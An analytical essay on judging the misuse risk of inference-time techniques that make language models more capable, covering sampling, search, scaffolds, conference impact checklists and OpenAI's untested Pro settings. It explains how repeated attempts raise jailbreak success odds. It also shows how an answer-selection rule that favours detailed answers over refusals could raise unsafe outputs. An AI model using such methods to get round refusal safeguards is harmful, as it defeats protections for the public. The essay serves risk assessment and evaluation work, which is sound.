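# Misuse risk from inference-time techniques that make language models more capable, and the case for judging it low

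## What inference-time techniques are and what counts as misuse risk

An inference-time technique changes how people run a trained language model without changing the model itself. Some techniques let a model solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, while others produce the same answers faster or for less money. A more capable or cheaper model also helps people who want to do harm, so each new technique raises a question about misuse. Researchers and companies tend to argue that the risk is low because they have released no new model, the underlying model has not changed, or only the speed has improved. These arguments are sometimes correct, but judging when they are requires some vocabulary and one short formula.

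### Training, weights and inference

A language model is a very large network whose connections have numerical strengths, called weights. Training sets the weights. In the first and most expensive stage, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. Later stages adjust the weights further, for instance by rewarding correct answers. Inference is the process by which the trained model responds to a user's request, producing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time with its weights fixed. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026) defines inference-time scaling as improving a model's performance during use without retraining it or changing its parameters (weights).

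For years, developers improved models mostly by training bigger ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from using more computation to produce an answer, called inference compute. This matters for risk because, if performance depends partly on inference compute, a model's effective abilities can keep rising after its developer has finished building it. A safety test at release measures the model at one level of inference compute, and users may later choose another.

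### Techniques that raise what a model can do

The simplest way to use more compute at inference time is to let the model write a longer chain of thought, the intermediate text it produces before it answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple way to do this, called *budget forcing*. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces the marker with the word "Wait", and the model continues, often by checking what it has just written. Accuracy rose as the software did this two, four and six times, though only up to a point. The software can also shorten the reasoning by inserting the end marker early, which makes the model answer with the reasoning it has done so far.

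In parallel sampling, the model produces several answers to one question, and a majority vote, a score from another model, or a test of each answer determines which one to use. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, give a toy program that asks a model to prove a theorem by contradiction and by induction, draws five attempts at each, and then asks the model which of the ten proofs is best.

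Search combines the two approaches. The model proposes several next steps, the software scores the partial solutions, and only the promising branches continue. The idea is older than language models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, whose neural network played far better with search than alone.

Another inference-time technique is the scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a division of labour. A scaffold can turn a system that answers questions into an agent that browses, runs code and keeps working until it finishes a task. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that the capability of such a system lies in the scaffold as much as in the model.

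Most of these methods need no access to the weights. As Welleck and colleagues note, they treat the model as a black box that a larger program calls, so anyone with an ordinary paid account can build them.

But more computation does not reliably improve results. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five low-cost models extra inference on mathematics, programming and multi-step computer tasks. On programming, GLM-5 went from 66% to 81% correct when it wrote two programs and submitted the one that passed more of the published examples. On multi-step tasks in a set of apps, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 49% to 34% when it stopped every two steps to review its progress.

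### Techniques that lower the cost of an answer

Faster decoding reduces the time or hardware needed to produce text without changing the text. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts text that the large one checks. Other techniques shorten the model's reasoning. In early stopping, software pauses at checkpoints in the chain of thought and estimates whether the model has reasoned enough. It may use the model's internal state, its confidence, or whether its tentative answers have stopped changing. If the estimate is high enough, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning.

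Efficiency techniques aim to provide the same ability for less money. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) audited ten early-stopping methods on five models and eight benchmarks, counting the tokens used by the checking itself. They found that the methods could not easily save tokens without losing accuracy, especially on coding and factual questions, and that no method was consistently best. So a claim that an efficiency technique "preserves capability" needs checking, because it may overstate how useful the technique is to everyone, including would-be attackers.

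Much of what is called "efficient reasoning" is not an inference-time technique. *Stop Overthinking* (Sui, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, classes a large group of methods as changes to the model, made through reinforcement learning that rewards short correct answers or fine-tuning (further training) on concise examples. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) divides the field into training-free methods, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and only the training-free methods leave the weights untouched. A group that retrains a model and publishes the new weights has released a new model, and cannot argue that the underlying model is unchanged. The distinction is also blurred for settings that only lengthen the reasoning, since long chains of thought work as well as they do largely because developers trained recent models to use them.

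Making a model more capable and making it cheaper to use overlap in practice. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training that also apply to inference. When a process becomes more efficient, an *access effect* lets more people reach a given level of performance because it costs less, and a *performance effect* lets anyone who keeps spending the same amount reach a higher level. For example, if a new method halves the price of a token, one user can get the same answer as before at half the price, while another can pay the old price for twice as many attempts. Longer reasoning, sampling, search and scaffolds mainly raise maximum performance, while faster decoding and shorter reasoning mainly cut costs. But a cost saving also raises maximum performance when someone reinvests it, and a technique that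 improves performance can cut costs when many samples from a small model replace a single answer from a large one.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at some task with probability p on each attempt. It fails with probability 1−p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1−p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1−p)^k

a quantity that researchers call pass@k, or coverage. Take a task at which the model succeeds 2% of the time. Fifty failures in a row have probability 0.98^50, about 0.36, so fifty attempts produce at least one success about 64% of the time. Ten attempts give 18%, and 228 give 99%. An evaluator who tried the task once, or five times, would probably have recorded that the model could not do it.

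The formula works with any definition of success. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, apply it to both mathematics problems and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusal training. An attack that usually fails on a single try may succeed at least once in a thousand tries.

The 64% figure depends on two conditions. The first is that the attempts must not all fail for the same reason. If the task requires a fact that the model never learned, the fiftieth attempt will fail just as the first did. An average success rate doesn't show whether this is happening. A 2% success rate over fifty different tasks might mean a 2% chance at each, in which case repetition helps a lot, or it might mean that the model always solves one task and never solves the other forty-nine, in which case repetition doesn't help.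 Kazdan and colleagues therefore define p separately for every problem and assume independent attempts with a fixed chance of success. They leave out retries that use information from earlier failures, such as repairing a program after reading its error message, where the real odds may be better than the formula gives.

Even when p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is above zero, it may be tiny. At p = 0.0002, fifty attempts give about a 1% chance of at least one success, and reaching 63% takes around 5,000. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that once a model has solved the easy problems, each additional one often takes exponentially more computation, so progress flattens at any practical budget.

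The other condition is that a person or program must recognise a successful attempt. According to *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), the model must generate at least one correct answer, and the checker must rank a correct answer highest. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, reports that a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced at least one correct answer within 100 samples for 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems, and within 10,000 samples for 98.44%. But when a majority vote or a scoring model had to pick the answer, the largest improvement from this hundredfold increase in samples was less than one percentage point, from 40.50% to 41.41%, because these methods often failed to pick a correct answer even when the model had produced one.

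Programs are different because a computer can run them. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing among three candidate programs for each of 500 model-and-problem pairs, using the same candidates for each method. Picking the candidate that passed the most published examples gave 453 correct submissions. Asking the model to judge gave 376, although the judge could use the examples too. Much of that gap arose because the judge sometimes returned nothing usable, and keeping an available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions. The automatic test still did better, and it took less compute.

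This is why security researchers worry more about repeated attempts than biologists do. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and an attacker with a copy of the target program can run each candidate and see whether it works, often within seconds, before resetting and trying the next. A model can write fifty versions of a laboratory protocol in minutes, and all of them may look plausible, but finding the one that works means carrying them out. Each try takes materials, equipment, practical skill and days or weeks of work, and a failed run may not show whether the protocol or the person was at fault.

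Evaluators face the same problem. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out in *The PPOu Framework* that deploying an AI-designed biological agent to see whether it works would clearly be unethical, so assessors rely on proxies such as examinations and controlled laboratory exercises. The contrast between biology and software is one of degree, though. Textbooks can answer some of the smaller questions within a protocol, and an attacker who has no copy of the target loses part of the software advantage, since a failed attempt on a live system may change it or alert its owner.

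### Dual use and marginal risk

Nearly everything above is dual use, meaning that it can be used for both good and harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the standard examples: a system that writes working code can help create malware, and one that summarises scientific literature might help someone plan an attack. Search engines and chemistry degrees are also dual use, so we can conclude very little about a technique's risk from that alone. The more useful concept is marginal risk, the harm that a technique adds beyond what is already possible without it.

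Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing the misuse risk of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The assessor identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, lists the existing defences, gives evidence of added risk, judges how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the assessment. The researchers checked seven published misuse analyses against these steps and found six incomplete.

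In February 2024, they also judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for one example, automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had fuzzers (tools that throw generated inputs at a program until it breaks), defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding with open ones. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described an AI agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and criminal and state-associated groups that were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. This does not by itself overturn a verdict about open-weight models, but a finding of low marginal risk can become outdated, and anyone reusing it should look at the evidence again.

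To judge the misuse risk of an inference-time technique, an assessor has to ask who it helps, with which task, how much it adds to what they could already do, and which safeguards stand in the way. Who it helps depends heavily on money. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a rapid shift towards inference at deployment would make open-weight models less important, since downloaded weights are worth less to someone who cannot pay to run them at length. A method that needs 10,000 samples favours states and companies, while people with less money benefit more from methods that make each sample cheaper.

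The task has to be specific, because results on one task do not transfer to others. An improvement from 2% to 64% on exploits is not evidence of improvement on protocols. Goldstein and Sastry add that doing something once is a weak indicator, and that attackers care about reliability, cost and ease of use. A tool that is expensive, unreliable and no better than existing malware is unlikely to attract many users.

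People most often skip the step of comparing a model's help with what is already available elsewhere. In a 2023 exercise that Goldstein and Sastry discuss, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and the result drew wide attention from policymakers. The exercise did not test whether a search engine would have done as well, and later studies that did measure the uplift had less clear results. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is cheap and available elsewhere, but finds that most evaluations still do not measure against such baselines.

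The right baseline for judging an inference-time technique can depend on safeguards. In the programming test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, solved 91 of 100 problems with one answer and 97 when it kept the better of two. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger closed model, solved 93 with one answer, at about half the cost of the two-sample method. These were harmless contest problems, and a four-problem gap is too small to rank the two systems. On skill and price, though, the second sample gave users little they could not already buy. But Opus runs only on servers where companies can refuse, filter and monitor requests, while users can download GPT-OSS-120B and run it wherever they like. For someone those safeguards would have stopped, the relevant baseline is GPT-OSS-120B answering once, and the second sample let it solve six more of the 100 problems.

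## Conference checklists and the reasons authors give for low risk

Many inference-time techniques first appear in academic papers, where authors often address misuse risk in only a few lines of a checklist. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring a statement on the wider effects of each submission in 2020. A year later it moved the subject into this checklist, which authors fill in and print after the paper. ICML, another large conference, requires an impact statement but offers a standard sentence for authors who see no particular consequence to highlight.

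### What NeurIPS asks

The checklist has sixteen questions. Authors answer each with Yes, No or N/A (not applicable) and add a sentence or two of justification. They also reproduce the NeurIPS guidelines for every question with their answers, so *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), a paper on choosing varied answers, contains the current wording.

Under "Broader impacts", NeurIPS asks whether the paper discusses both the good and the bad effects that the work might have on society. N/A means that the work has no societal impact, and authors who answer N/A or No should explain why. Authors should consider deliberate misuse as one of the possible harms. But NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, and it asks authors to point out a harmful use only if there is "a direct path" to one. For example, authors who improve the quality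 of generative models can legitimately point out that people could use the improvement to make deepfakes for disinformation, but authors who present a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not point out that it could help people train deepfake models faster.

An inference-time technique is generic, like the optimiser, but it also improves what a model produces, like the better generative model. The two examples differ in how much work remains for someone who wants to do harm. A faster optimiser only helps a person who has training data and can pay for a training run, whereas anyone who has already downloaded a model can apply a new sampling or search method as soon as they have the code. On that reading, the path to harm is fairly direct. But most of the papers discussed below test their methods on school and competition mathematics, and it is not obvious how to get from there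 to a working cyberattack, so authors who claim the exemption are not abusing the rule. NeurIPS left the guidelines on this question and the one about safeguards unchanged between 2025 and 2026, apart from typography.

The guidelines also suggest mitigations that authors could discuss, including gated release, monitoring for misuse, and "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML". The last of these helps if the concern is that only rich organisations can use a technology, but it may increase the risk of misuse because attackers get the cheaper tools too.

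The other relevant question, "Safeguards", is much narrower. It covers only whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. N/A means that the paper "poses no such risks", that is, no risks from releasing data or models. A paper about a new way to run existing models releases neither, so N/A is correct even if the method doubles a model's success rate at writing exploits. A reader who sees N/A next to the word "misuse" could easily mistake it for a judgment about the method's own misuse risk.

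*Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (Liang and Kawaguchi, 2026) presents a controller that decides after each round of inference whether to give the current best answer, fall back on a more conservative one, or run another round. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, it matched the accuracy of the best fixed budget with about 30% less computation. Liang and Kawaguchi answered N/A to the checklist question on safeguards because they release no new high-risk model or scraped dataset. In an appendix, they also write that cheaper reasoning can enable "larger-scale automated exam solving, spam, disinformation" and other mass-produced content. The two statements are consistent, since the first is about what they release and the second is about what people could do with the method.

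Five of the papers discussed here include a completed checklist. All five answer N/A on safeguards. On broader impacts, two answer N/A, one answers No and two answer Yes. These papers are not a representative sample, so the counts don't show how common each answer is. They do illustrate why we learn so little about this kind of work from the safeguards question, since a paper can answer N/A if its method leaves the model's weights unchanged, whatever else the method does.

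### No new model or dataset

The most common reason these papers give for low risk is that the authors have released nothing dangerous. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *eMoT*, answer N/A on safeguards because "We do not release new high-risk datasets or foundational pre-trained models." They add that the method runs on existing, publicly available models. They answer No on broader impacts and mention only the "generic dual-use nature" of language models.

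Their method gives a model a memory of procedures that have worked before. For each new problem, software extracts the main quantities and constraints, then retrieves the stored procedure with the best combination of similarity to the problem and past success. The model then writes an answer in words and, separately, a Python program that computes one. The software accepts the answer if the two agree; otherwise, the model reviews both and decides. Procedures gain points when they help and lose them when they go unused, and the software eventually deletes the lowest-scoring ones. With a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters, the system solved every problem in a test called Game of 24, up to 17.6% better than the baseline.

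The justification does establish that nobody gains new weights or a hazardous dataset from the paper, and that if someone applied the method to a hosted model that refuses harmful requests, the refusals and filters would still be in place. But it rests on the assumption that capability comes only from the weights. Here the interpreter and the stored procedures contribute too, as Ansari argues of scaffolds in general. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and a short program can solve it by trying every combination. A perfect score may therefore be largely due to the model's ability to run code. That makes it weak evidence of better reasoning, but a fair example of a capability that the system has and the model answering alone does not.

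Li and colleagues plan to release their code and store of procedures, which they list under a separate checklist question about new assets. This does not make their N/A wrong, because procedures for arithmetic puzzles are harmless. But the checklist allows researchers to treat software that improves a model as an asset that needs documentation and a licence, without having to consider whether it needs safeguards.

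The use of publicly available models is less reassuring than it sounds. A paper that uses them doesn't make them any more available, but they run without a provider's filters or monitoring, and a method tested on them works without those safeguards.

An evaluator could test the justification by running the same weights with and without the method on a task that matters for misuse, with the same computation for both. A clear difference would show that releasing no model is not enough to make the work low-risk. Li and colleagues found differences on mathematics and puzzles, so the test is worth running, but the result could differ on a misuse-related task.

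Sometimes a low-risk verdict is probably right even though the stated reason doesn't support it. Liang and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback*, describe a method for choosing which worked examples to show a model before it answers. An example can resemble a question in topic, wording or structure, and the method uses feedback from a few trials to infer which kind of resemblance matters. They answer N/A on safeguards because they release "no foundation model, scraped dataset, or other high-risk generative asset". Their results give a stronger reason for low concern. Accuracy on reasoning questions was 73.1%, against 72.3% for a tuned rule with fixed weights for each kind of resemblance, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.9 to 2.5 points. The method also took 45% longer. An attacker who already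 had the simpler rule would gain little from switching, at least on tasks like these. A later experiment could overturn this argument about marginal risk, unlike the statement that no model was released.

### Risks inherited from the base model

A more ambitious argument is that a technique cannot be riskier than the model it runs on. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* answers N/A to both questions for roughly this reason. Its justification is that the work is foundational, that its impacts are "inherited from whatever downstream system uses it", and that it poses no new risks "beyond those of the underlying base models".

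The paper addresses a common annoyance: ask a model for ten answers and they often turn out to be one answer in ten wordings. The proposed method, PoolDPP, has the model write a large pool of candidates and then picks a small set that is both good and varied. An embedding represents each candidate as an arrow whose direction stands for its meaning. The probability of choosing a set S is proportional to

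(product of the quality scores in S) × det(G)

where G is the table of similarities between the arrows in the set, and its determinant, det(G), measures how far apart they point. For a set of two, the determinant is 1 − s², where s is the similarity of the pair. Two near-copies with a similarity of 0.95 get a factor of about 0.10, and two answers with a similarity of 0.5 get 0.75. At equal quality, the varied pair is nearly eight times as likely to be chosen.

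The inheritance argument is literally true of PoolDPP, because it selects from answers the model has already written and so cannot return one the model never produces. The measurements also suggest little extra ability, at least in mathematics. On a set of school problems, ten ordinary samples included a correct answer 92.5% of the time at the best setting, and ten answers chosen by PoolDPP did so 91.5% of the time. PoolDPP improved only the variety of the answers. On ambiguous database questions, though, where a good set has to cover several readings, it improved the trade-off between covering the readings and avoiding wrong queries.

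But as a general defence of inference-time techniques, the argument depends on what "the risks of the base model" means. If it means everything the model could possibly write, then no sampling method adds anything, but neither does most training, because a language model gives every string of text some probability, however small. Even an untrained network could in principle produce a working exploit by chance, and nobody would assess its risk on that basis. An attacker cares how often a useful answer turns up and how hard it is to find. Repeated sampling can change both a great deal without making any new answer possible. For example, if each attempt has a 2% chance of success, fifty attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success.

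So authors who rely on inheritance assume that their method leaves these odds roughly unchanged. They can check this by comparing the method with ordinary sampling at the same budget, as the mathematics test above does. The comparison should also use a task where the method's strength would matter. PoolDPP's strength is variety, which helps little when a problem has one right answer but might help more when someone needs a thousand scam messages different enough to pass a duplicate filter. Counting how many messages get through with and without the method could refute the inheritance argument, even though the mathematics scores support it.

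### A general algorithm

In *ROBON*, Geuter and Kornhardt (2025) acknowledge that people can misuse language models, but see no need to discuss "negative impacts of language models in general" in a paper about a general algorithm. They give this as their reason for answering N/A on broader impacts, although strictly it is a reason for answering No, since N/A means that the work has no impact on society. They also answer N/A on safeguards, but there they consider only the data they use, in which they see no high risk of misuse.

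This argument is sensible as a guide to what belongs in a paper, since hundreds of papers repeating that language models can write spam would help nobody. But unless a particular method makes no difference to the general harms of language models, the argument leaves out the method's effect on them.

Geuter and Kornhardt argue that their method, RoBoN, does make a difference. Ordinary best-of-n samples n answers from one model in parallel and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. RoBoN divides the n answers among several models. At each step, every model has one answer waiting, and the software picks the best one based on its score and its agreement with the answers already chosen. Only the model that wrote that answer then produces another. With four models and 256 answers per question, RoBoN averaged 58.1% accuracy across five benchmarks, compared with 56.2% to 56.4% for best-of-n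 with each model alone. They stress that no single model reached RoBoN's accuracy, however many answers it wrote. On two of the benchmarks, the single models became less accurate with more answers, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the scoring model rates highly.

If a method lets a group of models do what none of them could do alone, the general harms of each model do not fully describe the harms of the group. Authors who present this gain as their paper's main contribution cannot easily dismiss it when they discuss misuse. They would need a reason to think that the gain does not extend to harmful tasks.

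Two facts about RoBoN support judging its misuse risk low, and neither appears in the checklist. Its gain is under two percentage points, with an uncertainty of a little over one point on each average. It also works only where software can immediately tell whether two answers are identical, as with the final number in a mathematics problem. Two exploits for the same flaw might share almost no code, so the agreement signal would need replacing before RoBoN could help to write one. Geuter and Kornhardt suggest comparing embeddings for open-ended tasks. If a version that did this improved results on security tasks, that would be evidence against the low-risk judgement.

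### Small models

Researchers who work on small models can also argue that dangerous abilities are found in frontier models (the most capable at a given time), not in models with a few billion parameters. An attacker who can get a stronger model has no use for a technique that slightly improves a weak one.

In *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025) taught models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to repair faulty Python programs through a text editor. The model makes one small edit at a time, such as replacing a line, and sees the test results before making the next. Models of up to 3 billion parameters did better this way than when they answered directly, while training the same models to reason in ordinary prose brought no such gain. Someone who wants code repaired would still do better to start with a bigger model.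 Before this training, and with three worked examples in the prompt, the 1-billion-parameter model repaired 0.15% of the test programs on a single attempt, the 3-billion-parameter model 1.44%, and the 8-billion-parameter model 23.3%, although the largest had already received instruction training that the other two had not.

Rainone and colleagues trained their models in two stages, first on synthetic demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded working repairs, so this is not strictly an inference-time technique. If they published the trained weights, the safeguards question would apply as usual.

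The argument from size assumes that the attacker can get a better model and that the technique does not also work on better models. The first assumption is often true. The second needs testing for each technique, and some results count against it. In *Beyond the Frontier*, Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) applied a search method to two Qwen models and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter model rose from 34.1% with a single answer to 50.6% with search, above the 7-billion-parameter model's 44.1% with a single answer. This comparison somewhat overstates the small model's ability, because a separate 7-billion-parameter model scored every step of the search, and the search used around 15,500 tokens per problem, compared with under 800 for a single answer. But a majority vote over 32 answers, which needs no scoring model, also raised the small model to 44.9%,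 slightly above the larger model's single-answer score.

The larger model also improved, from 44.1% to 54.7%, which matters more for misuse. It gained about ten points, compared with sixteen for the small model. This gives some support to the argument from size, since the benefit may shrink as models improve, but results from two models of 3 and 7 billion parameters are weak evidence about frontier models. Li and colleagues present their method as a way to boost smaller models that also offers lessons for developing larger ones. Authors who expect a method to carry over to larger models cannot also argue that it is low risk because they tested it only on small ones.

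### Papers that name a misuse

Tran and colleagues do discuss misuse. Their method keeps old partial solutions and lets the search return to them. A typical search permanently discards those that its scoring model rates low, and because the ratings are unreliable, it sometimes discards one that would have led to the right answer. In one version of the method, the software draws a random subset of the saved solutions at each step and continues from the highest-rated in that subset, so that it doesn't pick the same few overrated solutions every time. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this version averaged 54.7% with about 16,300 tokens per problem, compared with 52.6% and about 24,900 tokens for picking the best of 32 complete answers.

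In their broader impacts statement, they write that better reasoning for fewer tokens "can increase the practical capability of LLM-based systems" and may enable misuse. They thus acknowledge that a method can matter for misuse without any new model, a point missing from the other justifications. They also count it as a benefit that the method needs no training and so may "lower the barrier to improving the performance of existing models". The same property creates a risk, because it would lower the barrier for attackers as well as for students and small companies.

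Their example of misuse is faster production of convincing but incorrect outputs when the scoring model is unreliable. That is a real problem, but an odd example for a method meant to get more answers right. An attacker looking for a software flaw would want correct answers, so the method would help them when it works as intended.

Liang and Kawaguchi's paper on the controller mentions spam and disinformation, which are more recognisable as misuse but have little to do with the method. A spammer needs only one passable message at a time, and a model can already write that in a single attempt, so a controller that saves computation on 48-sample mathematics searches would save the spammer almost none. The controller also has to learn from tasks with known right answers, which writing spam doesn't have.

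A Yes on the checklist also doesn't guarantee that the paper contains the discussion the answer describes. For the same paper, Liang and Kawaguchi state in the checklist that the appendix covers "deployment mitigations", but the passage on broader impacts contains none. In the checklist of their Bayesian paper, they cite a section for the risks of "manipulative preference inference or personalization". That would be a risk specific to the method, which infers what a user prefers from small amounts of feedback. The section covers bias, error and the need for human oversight, but does not mention manipulation.

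### The case for the exemption

These examples support the view that NeurIPS is right to excuse generic algorithms. Even authors who try to name a misuse tend to choose one that has little to do with their method. This is unsurprising, since a specialist in sampling algorithms has no special knowledge of what limits a criminal group or a would-be bioterrorist. People can also find a method's main use years later, when they combine it with models and tools that did not exist when the paper was written. If every paper had to include a forecast of misuse, most would contain the same paragraph about spam and deepfakes, and readers would learn to skip it. The rare author who did identify a specific and serious misuse might also give attackers an idea.

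Authors also have some incentive to understate misuse risk. In its guidelines on limitations, NeurIPS promises to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty, but its guidelines on broader impacts contain no such promise. Authors who volunteer a serious misuse therefore have some reason to worry about how reviewers will respond, while those who write a bland statement do not.

This is a strong case against requiring forecasts but a weaker one for saying nothing, because authors already know things about their methods that would help others judge the risk. They know how much a method improves results over ordinary sampling with the same model and budget, whether it depends on a way of checking or scoring answers, and how specialised that checking or scoring is. For example, the search by Tran and colleagues relies on a scoring model trained on mathematics, so anyone applying it to another field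 would first have to find or build a scoring model for that field.

Most of this information is already in the papers, under results and limitations. Authors could copy the relevant facts into the answer on broader impacts in a few sentences, without speculating. Geuter and Kornhardt, for example, could have written that RoBoN gains about two points on mathematics and science questions, needs answers that software can compare exactly, and has not been tried on code. Readers who disagreed with the conclusion they drew from these facts would then know which experiment to run.

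Authors would often be the wrong people to test a technique on real exploits. Such a test requires isolated computer systems, security expertise and care over who sees the results, and a two-person academic team is unlikely to have all of these. Companies that sell access to models, and governments that test them, are better placed to measure how extra inference affects performance on dangerous tasks.

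## OpenAI's Pro settings: the same model with more computation per answer

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its reasoning models, which spend more computation on each answer. At every release, it has to decide whether safety tests of the ordinary model are enough. It usually says they are, because Pro runs the same model. Academic authors make a similar argument about unchanged weights, but OpenAI can check it on dangerous tasks, and it published some results in 2026.

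### One model, several attempts

When developers release a model, they normally publish a system card, a document that reports their safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as the company's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, in a setting that uses parallel inference compute. A reader commenting on *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026), a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, suggested that this setting uses parallel sampling, with software selecting the best of several chains of thought. The user sees one answer, but waits longer and pays much more for it.

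Pro's predecessor, o3-pro, had no system card of its own. For GPT-5, OpenAI explained that it did not rerun the tests on Pro because Pro is the ordinary model in a different setting, so the ordinary model's results are "strong proxies". This explanation opens a chapter on the model's behaviour, including whether it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and avoids deceiving users.

Whether a behaviour score carries over to Pro depends on how the software selects an answer. On a set of jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking responded safely 99.5% of the time. Suppose Pro made eight independent attempts at each prompt (a number chosen only for illustration). If the software picked an attempt at random, the rate of unsafe answers would stay at 0.5%. If it followed the majority, the rate would fall almost to zero. If it preferred any detailed answer to a refusal, the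 rate would rise to 1 − 0.995^8, or about 4%. The real differences would probably be smaller, because a few prompts may account for most of the failures. OpenAI knows its selection rule and could check the effect with a modest sample of prompts, but outsiders can't see the separate attempts.

Results from testing the ordinary model for dangerous capabilities are harder to apply to Pro, because Pro is meant to perform better. OpenAI accepted this for biology. It tested Pro there as well because parallel compute can raise some scores and the ordinary model was already near the High threshold, according to a passage from the GPT-5 card that Mahajan and the co-author quote. High is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known severe threat.

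This is a sensible rule for deciding when to test, because a small gain matters most when the ordinary model is just below a threshold. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking itself as High as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way, so the decision for GPT-5 did not depend on Pro.

### Two releases without Pro results

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026. According to Mahajan and a co-author, OpenAI published no safety results for either, and the GPT-5.4 system card covered only the ordinary model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

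They noticed the gap by accident. They had meant to run ordinary GPT-5.2 on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, but ran Pro instead and spent $6,000. On questions about scientific figures, Pro without tools did about as well as a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, with tools. They looked for OpenAI's safety results to compare with theirs and found none.

OpenAI did publish general capability scores for GPT-5.4 Pro. The model led Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on four of the five benchmarks that Mahajan and the co-author compared, though its lead on one was only 0.1 points. They concluded it was probably the best system in the world for several tasks that matter for catastrophic risk, including biology research and running cyberattacks.

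That conclusion was plausible in March 2026, but it doesn't show how much risk the Pro setting adds. The comparison was with rival companies' models, and some or all of Pro's lead might have come from GPT-5.4 itself, which OpenAI had tested. To measure the setting's effect, one would have to compare GPT-5.4 Pro with GPT-5.4 Thinking on the same dangerous-capability tests.

Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic misuse risk, largely because OpenAI's filters for biological, chemical and similar content would apply to Pro too. They objected that outsiders could no longer tell how capable the best available system was, and that the omission set a bad precedent. They proposed that one to three people at an existing organisation should prepare a standard set of tests and run it whenever a company releases a major model without a substantive system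 card. They wrote that the main obstacle was cost.

After readers pointed out that Pro was probably a scaffold around the ordinary model, the post was corrected but kept its recommendations. The argument for keeping them was that people who misuse AI use whole systems, and that OpenAI itself treats Pro as more capable by charging much more for it and listing it as a separate model for developers.

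Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had raised the issue earlier in response to the missing system card for o3-pro. Brundage pointed out that the term "system card" implies that the model isn't the only thing that matters. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would be similar and staff had more urgent work, it should have said so.

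Brundage's request is much easier to meet than a demand for a full set of tests on every setting, because a company would only need to write a paragraph explaining which results it is carrying over and why. The GPT-5 card contained such an explanation. If Mahajan and the co-author are right, OpenAI oddly gave none for the two Pro releases that followed. They allowed that OpenAI may have tested both releases privately, but doubted that any such tests were as thorough as those for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

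### What GPT-5.5 Pro scored

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) again generally treats the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's. But OpenAI tests Pro separately in "certain cases", where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This partly answers Brundage, although OpenAI does not say how it picks the cases.

One of them tested tacit laboratory knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up by doing an experiment or by knowing someone who has. OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to cover all five stages of creating a biological threat. The expert baseline, which uses the experts' most common answer to each question, is 80%. GPT-5.5 scored below that when OpenAI excluded refusals, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%.

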